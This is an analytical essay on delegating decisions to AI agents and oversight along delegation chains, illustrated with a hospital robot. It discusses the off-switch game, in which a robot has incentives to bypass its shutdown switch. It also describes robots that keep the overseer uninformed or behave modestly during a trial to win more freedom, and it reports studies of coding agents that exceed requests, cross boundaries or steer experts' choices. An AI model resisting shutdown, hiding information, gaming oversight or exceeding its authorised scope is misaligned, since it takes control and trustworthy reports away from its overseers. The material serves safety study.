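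The difference between the two arrangements, 0.54, is the chance that both are informed (0.27) multiplied by what the nurse loses from the robot's choice (2). The delegator therefore loses something by giving up formal authority whenever aims differ. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving it up anyway is initiative, because a pharmacist whom the nurse can overrule has less reason to investigate the dressings. Suppose he becomes informed 50% of the time if she can overrule him and 70% if she can't, and his favourite is also worth 8 to her. If her own chance of being informed is 30%, her expected payoff is 5.8 if she keeps authority and 6.5 if she gives it to him.

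A robot that runs the same search either way provides no such benefit. In this model the nurse should keep formal authority over it, and delegating would need another justification, such as a decision that can't wait for her.

Formal authority also affects what a subordinate tells its superior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from helping its superior become better informed only if β exceeds e. Here β is the share of its best possible payoff that the subordinate receives when the superior chooses, and e is the subordinate's chance of being informed. A robot with e = 0.9 and β = 0.5 would do better by its own measure if it left the nurse uninformed. This gives a hospital a reason to get stock and price data directly from its own systems, especially when the robot is very capable.

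Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval but the superior can stop it at some loss. If reversing an order loses 5 units of value, and the better dressing would be worth either 2 or 10 more, the nurse intervenes only in the second case. The robot keeps some freedom in small matters because correcting it would lose more than it gained.

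Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this trade-off to a principal who can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. In their model, the AI's choices are better aligned with the principal's aims, but the person needs a motive to learn about the options. When the principal needs the person to make that effort, she is more likely to give the person authority. She may also invest less in the AI's reliability, or adopt an AI that may be biased. When a hospital lets software choose every dressing, its pharmacists may stop studying dressings, which matters if the software still depends on their knowledge.

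### The off-switch game

An off switch keeps control with the delegator only if the machine leaves it working. A machine that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the objective once switched off. Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by altering the machine's objective, and found that at best the machine became indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

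In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose a different solution. Their robot is designed to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the utility is 0.

Suppose the robot gives an action a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the nurse and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the nurse always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action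 could be either good or bad.

This works only if the switch carries information about the action. If a faulty circuit cut the power half the time regardless of the action, waiting would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would do better to bypass the circuit.

Now let the nurse err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e,

which exceeds 0.2 only while e is below 0.4. A robot that was 95% sure of the action would defer only if e were below 0.05. In this symmetric case, the robot should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

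In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot so uncertain that it nearly always deferred reduced its usefulness. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

The original analysis of the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution when the human is fallible, and that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the choice depends on only five statistics, though a designer still has to estimate them for real people.

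A rational human can also be wrong because she lacks information. Suppose the robot has just learned that a lift is working again, while the nurse still believes it is out of order. She would reasonably stop a good delivery, and a robot that knew this would do better by bypassing her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who see only part of the situation. The robot could tell the nurse about the lift, but telling her would not work if the evidence were too complicated for her to absorb before she had to decide.

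The robot may also stop deferring as it learns, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the nurse errs 20% of the time. At 60% confidence the robot defers, because deferring is worth 0.4 and acting only 0.2. If it then reads the patient's chart and becomes 95% confident, acting is worth 0.9 and deferring only 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

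People want an off switch mainly in case the robot's beliefs are wrong, which weakens the defence that a robot with accurate beliefs is right to stop deferring to someone less reliable. If the robot is 95% confident when the evidence justifies only 60%, it acts with a true expected value of 0.2, when deferring would have given 0.4. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), with examples in which errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works. A hospital could follow this advice by installing a switch that cuts the motor's power and that the robot's planning software cannot access.

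The last objection is that the robot in the game has no aim of its own that competes with the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the game with principal-agent models, explaining that their robot and human differ only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance.

The robot may stop deferring to the nurse if its aims differ from hers. Suppose its software scores every completed action m points higher than she does. If the robot is 60% confident that an action is good and the nurse judges perfectly, acting scores 0.2 + m and deferring scores 0.6 × (1 + m). Deferring is better only if m is below 1, when the software still scores a bad action lower than no action, as the nurse does. Once m exceeds 1, the robot's gain from a bad action outweighs the harm to her, and it has an incentive to bypass her switch even though her judgment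 is perfect.

### Telling a different aim from a lack of skill

These models separate two causes of bad results, differing aims and inaccuracy, that a success rate combines. The glove robot always brings 20 boxes too many, while an inaccurate robot is equally likely to bring 20 too many or 20 too few. Both miss by 20 every day, so a nurse who counted misses would trust them equally. But a cap of 80 boxes is enough for the glove robot, while the inaccurate robot also needs a minimum of 20. A better sensor could improve the inaccurate robot but would not help the glove robot, which already knows the right quantity.

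The glove robot also has disposition, at least in the sense of willingness and persistence, since it accepts every job and finishes it. A nurse therefore needs a separate belief about whether the robot's aims match hers. The same question arises when an AI agent exceeds its authorised scope, because it may have misread the limits or been pursuing something they ruled out.

A consistent excess of 20 boxes doesn't prove that the robot's aims differ from the nurse's either, because a miscalibrated counter would also produce it. The nurse could test this by deducting 20 boxes from every request. A robot with a faulty counter would keep making the same requests, so its deliveries would become correct, but a robot that was maximising revenue and could learn would start to ask for 40 boxes too many.

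That response makes autonomy harder to adjust. A delegator can safely look at a well-meaning delegatee's choice and then take the decision back. But when the glove robot requests 50 boxes, the nurse can infer that the ward needs 30, so she is tempted to cut the order to 30. If the robot expects this, she can no longer infer the need from its requests. The cap works because she commits to accepting any quantity below it. She can still change the cap for future days, but a robot that will benefit from a higher cap has a reason to order modestly during a trial month.

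The basic models avoid this difficulty because the delegator grants discretion only once. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal who deals with a long series of agents, and find that for small biases a threshold remains the best rule under almost all distributions. But their agents are short-lived, so the result does not cover a single robot that builds a good record to win more freedom.

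Like the models for transferring decisions, these models leave out plans. The delegated task in the glove problem is a single number, and neither the projects in Aghion and Tirole's model nor the action in the off-switch game has internal steps.

Most of this work also treats one decision at a time. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that constraining several decisions jointly can do better. Suppose the robot restocks both gloves and masks, the two needs are independent and uniform, and b is 0.5 for each, so discretion over either is worthless. The nurse can instead fix the total at 100 boxes and let the robot divide it. The robot is biased toward overstocking both items by the same amount, so the bias cancels out and the robot divides the boxes according to the ward's needs. The expected loss for the two items together falls to 0.083, from the 0.167 that is the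 best separate settings for gloves and masks can achieve.

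## Chains of delegation among people and AI agents

The hospital robot can also delegate. Suppose the nurse asks it at 13:30 to get a drug to the ward by 14:00, and the only lift it fits into breaks down. The robot passes the job to the pharmacy's software scheduling agent, which sends a porter up the stairs. The chain now has three links: nurse to robot, robot to scheduling agent, and scheduling agent to porter. The nurse did not choose the porter and may not know about him. If the drug doesn't arrive, she may not know whom to hold responsible. It is also unclear whether her request to the robot gave the porter permission to open the ward's cabinet.

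### Responsibility along the chain

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility that leaves the delegator responsible as well. In their formal language, Tₓα means that x is responsible for the execution of an action α, and SₓA means that x is responsible for achieving a state of affairs A. Neither formula specifies who does the work, so the robot can satisfy Tᵣα by carrying the drug or by getting someone else to carry it.

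Nesting these formulas expresses delegation. SₙTᵣα means that the nurse, n, is responsible for the robot, r, being responsible for α. Two conclusions follow:

- SₙTᵣα → Tᵣα: the robot is responsible for the action.
- SₙTᵣα → Tₙα: the nurse is responsible for it too.

The rule that keeps the nurse responsible comes from the logician Brian Chellas, who based it on the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself.

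Let a be the scheduling agent and p the porter. If each link brings about the next and the porter delivers the drug, SₙSᵣSₐTₚα holds. Norman and Reed have matching rules for S, and applying all the rules link by link gives Tₚα, Tₐα, Tᵣα and Tₙα, so all four parties are responsible for the delivery. The logic has no degrees of responsibility, so it can't express that the nurse, who made one request, is less responsible than the porter.

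These formulas hold only when the delivery succeeds, because SₓA implies that A is true. If the drug never arrives, the commitments remain. In Norman and Reed's account, an instruction given with suitable authority creates a commitment from its recipient to its issuer. The porter is therefore committed to the scheduling agent, the scheduling agent to the robot, and the robot to the nurse. Identifying whose mistake caused the loss requires a model of causes, which Norman and Reed deliberately leave out of the logic.

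The distinction between actions and results matters most when a delegatee is asked for one and delegates the other. The nurse asked for a result, the drug on her ward. The scheduling agent gave the porter an action, "Carry this box to the third floor." If the ward moved to the second floor last week, the porter has done what the agent asked, but the robot and the agent have not achieved what the nurse asked for. Norman and Reed count it as an advantage that a delegator can specify an action without an intended result, whereas Falcone and Castelfranchi always pair the two. Pairing them has an advantage in a chain, because a porter who knew that the drug was for the nurse's ward might notice that the address was out of date.

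A delegator can also forbid onward delegation. For a controlled drug, the nurse might not want the robot to pass the task on. Norman and Reed express this by adding a guard to the instruction: Tᵣα, and for every other agent z, not SᵣT_zα. The robot must see that the drug gets carried without making anyone else responsible for carrying it. If a second nurse independently sends a porter, the robot has not broken the rule. Banning a "delegate" command wouldn't work, since many kinds of message can delegate a task.

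Delegating to a group requires a further rule. Suppose the scheduling agent messages four porters, "One of you take this up." On Norman and Reed's stronger reading, each porter is responsible for ensuring that at least one of them is responsible for the delivery, so each has a reason to find out whether a colleague has gone. If the instruction meant only that some porter is responsible, no particular porter would have failed when nobody went. Norman and Reed generalise their reading to a minimum team size, which would suit a trolley that takes two people to lift.

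Standing permissions raise the question of how far responsibility extends to later events. In Norman and Reed's example, a consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and kills his family. Under their preferred rule, the consultant is responsible for making the killings possible, which may amount to negligence. They reject a stronger rule, under which the consultant could be responsible for the killings themselves, because it is inconsistent with most legal systems. By the same reasoning, a nurse who lets the robot use porters at any time is responsible for creating the risk of dropped boxes, but not for every box a porter later drops.

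### Trust along the chain

The logic barely covers trust. Norman and Reed point out that a teacher may delegate a task to students she believes are incapable of it. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, by contrast, a delegator must believe that the delegatee can succeed.

Adding links usually lowers the delegator's trust in the result. Suppose the robot, the scheduling agent and the porter each do their part correctly 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones have done theirs. The errand then succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is below the nurse's threshold of 0.8.

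Checks at each link can make up for this. If every delegator detects 80% of its delegatee's failures in time and can repair 90% of those, each link succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.972, and the chain succeeds about 92% of the time. But the nurse carries out only one of these checks. For the rest, she relies on the robot and the scheduling agent to supervise well, which is a different skill from making deliveries.

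Checks are also less useful if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the delegatee. Suppose the robot and the software it supervises run on the same AI model and misread the same labels. If shared errors like these cut all three detection rates from 80% to 20%, the chain would succeed only 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could let failures cascade through many agents at once.

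### How Intelligent AI Delegation works

Delegation chains are central to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind's framework for people delegating to AI agents and for agents delegating to each other or to people. Tomašev and colleagues cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 theory of delegation and 2002 paper on degrees of autonomy, but do not adopt the pair's levels of delegation or help. The framework has no equation for choosing a delegatee or a level of autonomy, and the paper reports no experiment.

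A delegator first assesses the task on eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background information the task needs, and how sensitive it is) and subjectivity. Verifiability and reversibility affect the later steps most. If a result is easy to check, as when software must pass a set of tests, the delegator can use a delegatee it doesn't trust. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it needs either a highly trusted delegatee or resource-intensive oversight. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than writing a draft does.

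The delegator then decides how much to leave open. In atomic execution, the delegatee follows a strict specification of a narrow task, much as in closed delegation. In open-ended delegation, it may break an objective into parts and pursue subgoals it chooses. The delegator may even ask it to find other delegatees and assign the parts to them.

"Contract-first decomposition" requires a delegator to keep splitting a task until someone can precisely check the result of each piece it hands over. "See that the ward has what it needs" would be too vague to check this way. The robot could split it into counting the stock, comparing the count with a list of minimum quantities, and fetching what is missing. A scanner or a colleague could check each of these.

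Splitting a task into parts doesn't always make the result verifiable. For a substitute drug, software can check the stock, the dose and the recorded allergies separately, but a drug that passes all three checks may still be wrong for the patient, and further splitting wouldn't help. Tomašev and colleagues allow the delegator to assign such pieces to people, so the rule still depends on human judgment where checking is hardest. They also acknowledge that negotiation and verification can take more effort than a small task is worth, and would exempt short, routine tasks from the procedure.

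They favour finding delegatees through markets in which agents and people bid for tasks. The agreement between delegator and delegatee would specify how to verify the result, how often the delegatee reports, and what compensation it gets if the delegator cancels.

### When to delegate again

Circumstances can change after the agreement, so the framework lists five external and four internal triggers for reconsidering a delegation. The examples here apply them to the porter's errand.

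| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The request changes | The nurse now wants a syrup |
| The delegator cancels | The patient goes home |
| A resource fails or becomes more expensive | The pharmacy's label printer breaks |
| A more urgent task arrives | The emergency department needs the porter |
| A security system detects harmful behaviour | The scheduling agent opens unrelated patient records |
| Performance falls below the agreed level | The porter is running ten minutes late |
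| The delegatee exceeds its budget | The job turns out to need two porters |
| An intermediate result fails a check | The label shows the wrong strength |
| The delegatee stops responding | The porter doesn't answer his pager |

After detecting a trigger, the delegator diagnoses the cause, judges how quickly it must act, and compares possible responses. It can adjust the terms, give part of the task to someone else, or divide the whole task again. It can re-delegate automatically after a reversible failure, but when an irreversible and critical task fails, it must terminate the task or let a human decide. The scheduling agent could replace a late porter on its own, but it should stop the errand and contact the nurse if the label is wrong and the patient is about to take the drug.

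Switching delegatees too readily also causes problems. A task might pass back and forth between two barely qualified delegatees, for instance when each falls behind as soon as it takes over. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees for repeated re-delegation. They also propose a standard format for saving partial work, so that a replacement doesn't have to start again. The porter, for example, could leave the box at a known desk on the second floor.

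### Trust, reputation and liability

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish trust from reputation, which is a public, verifiable history of an agent's work. They define trust less consistently, first as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can do the task within its limits and in line with its intent, and shortly afterwards as the private threshold a delegatee must meet. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish the degree of belief from the threshold.

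A general reputation score can also be misleading. Suppose an agent has handled 90 glove orders with 95% success and ten drug substitutions with 50% success. Its overall score is 90.5% because most of its tasks were glove orders. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their scores by accepting only easy tasks. They propose using signed credentials instead, each covering a particular skill. An agent with a strong record would gain authority, while one with a weak record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight.

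In the proposed framework, each delegator checks its own delegatee and passes a signed report up the chain. The robot would receive the scheduling agent's report on the porter, and the nurse would receive the robot's report together with the earlier signatures. A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't prove that the scheduling agent looked at the box, so the framework has a third party certify how each agent monitors others.

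Liability would follow the same links. If the porter loses the drug, the nurse holds the robot liable, and the robot seeks compensation from the scheduling agent. No one may escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. In a long chain, the nurse could still be left waiting for a distant claim to succeed, so the framework adds "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

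An agent can accept liability only if someone will pay. The framework has delegatees deposit money before they start, and it includes insurers. A deposit could cover a lost box of gloves but is unlikely to cover a patient's injury, so the hospital or a supplier would have to accept liability for the robot. This fits Bradshaw and colleagues' view that only people bear responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against placing a person in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

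### Stated permissions and enforced ones

A chain passes on instructions as well as liability, and an agent may go beyond those instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study summarised in Playtech's Romanian news article *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, covered about 7,500 runs of four coding agents, which write and run software for a user. In one comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never went beyond the request when its instructions included a sentence about obtaining the user's consent, but did so in 17.1% of runs when researchers removed that sentence.

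An agent may drop such a sentence each time it hands over a task. If each of three agents keeps it with probability 0.9 when writing instructions for the next, the sentence reaches the end of the chain 73% of the time. Based on the study's figures, the last agent would exceed the request in about 4.6% of runs, even though the original delegator had asked for consent every time.

The other study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave three agents 2,208 underspecified requests to manage computer systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The study distinguishes acting on the wrong target from doing more than the request allowed. If an agent is permitted to delete a server and deletes the wrong one, a rule that restricts only operations would not stop it.

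An agent may not keep to its stated permissions, so some limits need software outside the agent to enforce them, as KAoS does with policies. Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens", credentials to which each party can add restrictions. An agent that delegates onward may pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs. Suppose the nurse's credential lets the robot collect one named drug until 14:00. The robot limits the scheduling agent's copy to the main pharmacy, and the agent gives the porter a copy that expires at 13:55. The porter may do only what all three versions permit, so he can collect only the named drug, from the main pharmacy, before 13:55. He can't use the credential to open the controlled-drugs cupboard, because the nurse never granted that.

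The porter may still need permissions that the nurse cannot give, such as a badge for the service stairs. The hospital would issue that badge separately, so an auditor who followed only the nurse's credential would miss part of what he could do.

Revocation is harder than expiry, because the cancellation has to reach every lock. If the nurse cancels at 13:45, a lock with a live connection can refuse the porter at once, but an offline lock will accept his credential until it expires at 13:55. If a 30-minute credential is cancelled at a random moment, an offline lock will accept it for another 15 minutes on average. With five-minute credentials this falls to two and a half minutes, but the porter has to renew more often. Tomašev and colleagues propose revoking credentials automatically along the whole chain when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. The continuous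 checks in *Overlaying Governance* would serve a similar purpose.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) puts part of the DeepMind framework into working software for agents that spend money. The protocol's eight checks cover the size of a payment, the time, the recipient's address, the payment network, the type of operation, first payments to a new recipient, the remaining balance and the total budget. A payment goes ahead if it passes all eight, and otherwise goes to the owner for approval. Major changes to the rules, such as a higher spending limit, require biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint. Owners can delegate through at most five levels.

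These checks protect the owner only if the agent has no other way to sign payments. Wang states this assumption and describes how to isolate the signing software from the agent. The checks also don't test whether a purchase is sensible. A robot buying unnecessary gloves from an approved supplier would pass them until the budget ran out. Wang maps the framework's requirement for trust and reputation to identity certificates, but knowing who controls an agent is only a first step towards knowing how reliable it is.

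Wang sets a target of automatically blocking at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. This is a hypothesis, and the paper specifies how to test it. Even if it holds, most of the alarms could be false. If ten in every 10,000 requests are unauthorised, the software would block nine of them and could interrupt about 500 legitimate ones. An owner who keeps approving harmless payments may stop reading the requests.

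### When consent does not carry over

A credential can grant less access at each link in a delegation chain and still reach a party that nobody agreed to include. Suppose a patient lets the robot read her allergy record to choose a substitute drug. The robot sends the list of allergies to the scheduling agent, which forwards one entry to a supplier's agent to ask about ingredients. Each recipient sees less than the one before, so the permissions have narrowed correctly. But the patient agreed only to let the hospital's robot see her record, and the supplier now has part of it.

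Haklidir calls this problem "consent chain degradation" in the title of a 2026 paper on multi-agent systems with physical bodies. Each step can look like a small extension of the last. If the patient would accept each step with probability 0.9, given that she had accepted the earlier ones, the chance that she would object to at least one step in a chain of three is 27%. None of the agents would detect this, because each compares its request only with the one it received.

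Tomašev and colleagues describe a related weakness using an idea from organisation studies, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. In a long chain of compliant agents, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down. The researchers want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context. The supplier's agent, however, lacks the context to do this. It would be more reliable to attach the patient's terms to the data, including who may see it and for what purpose, and to ask her again before the data leaves the hospital.

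### What users approve in practice

Asking a person again helps only if that person considers the question. Most of the evidence on this concerns coding agents and comes from Anthropic, which sells one. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a study of autonomy in practice that Anthropic published in February 2026 analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%.

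Both changes fit a move from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, experienced users delegate more openly while keeping control. But the people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who liked the agent from the start, so the difference may partly reflect who stayed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the setting simply because they preferred more independence.

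Anthropic also concluded that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. The 99.9th percentile duration of uninterrupted work steps grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The research organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two durations are not comparable, because METR's figure measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs. A 50% success rate would also be a poor reason to stop supervising a model.

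Manual approval may offer little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show inattention. However, users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about one command.

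Anthropic tested attention directly by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replacing one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user in "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

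People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Despite these limitations, a detection rate of 5% would make human approval almost useless as a check at the end of a long chain.

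Auto mode hands the check to a third party, a classifier. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's rule, this saves the user work without making the agent more autonomous. The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so automatic approval is now a weaker sign of users' trust. The change also illustrates Feng and colleagues' argument that an agent's autonomy is a design decision.

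Experts, too, may let an agent shape their decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour when more than one was reasonable, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be favoured, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it at most half the time. The agent therefore largely determined choices that the analysts had the right to make. An analyst who then delegates the next step to a colleague passes on the agent's preference as his own.
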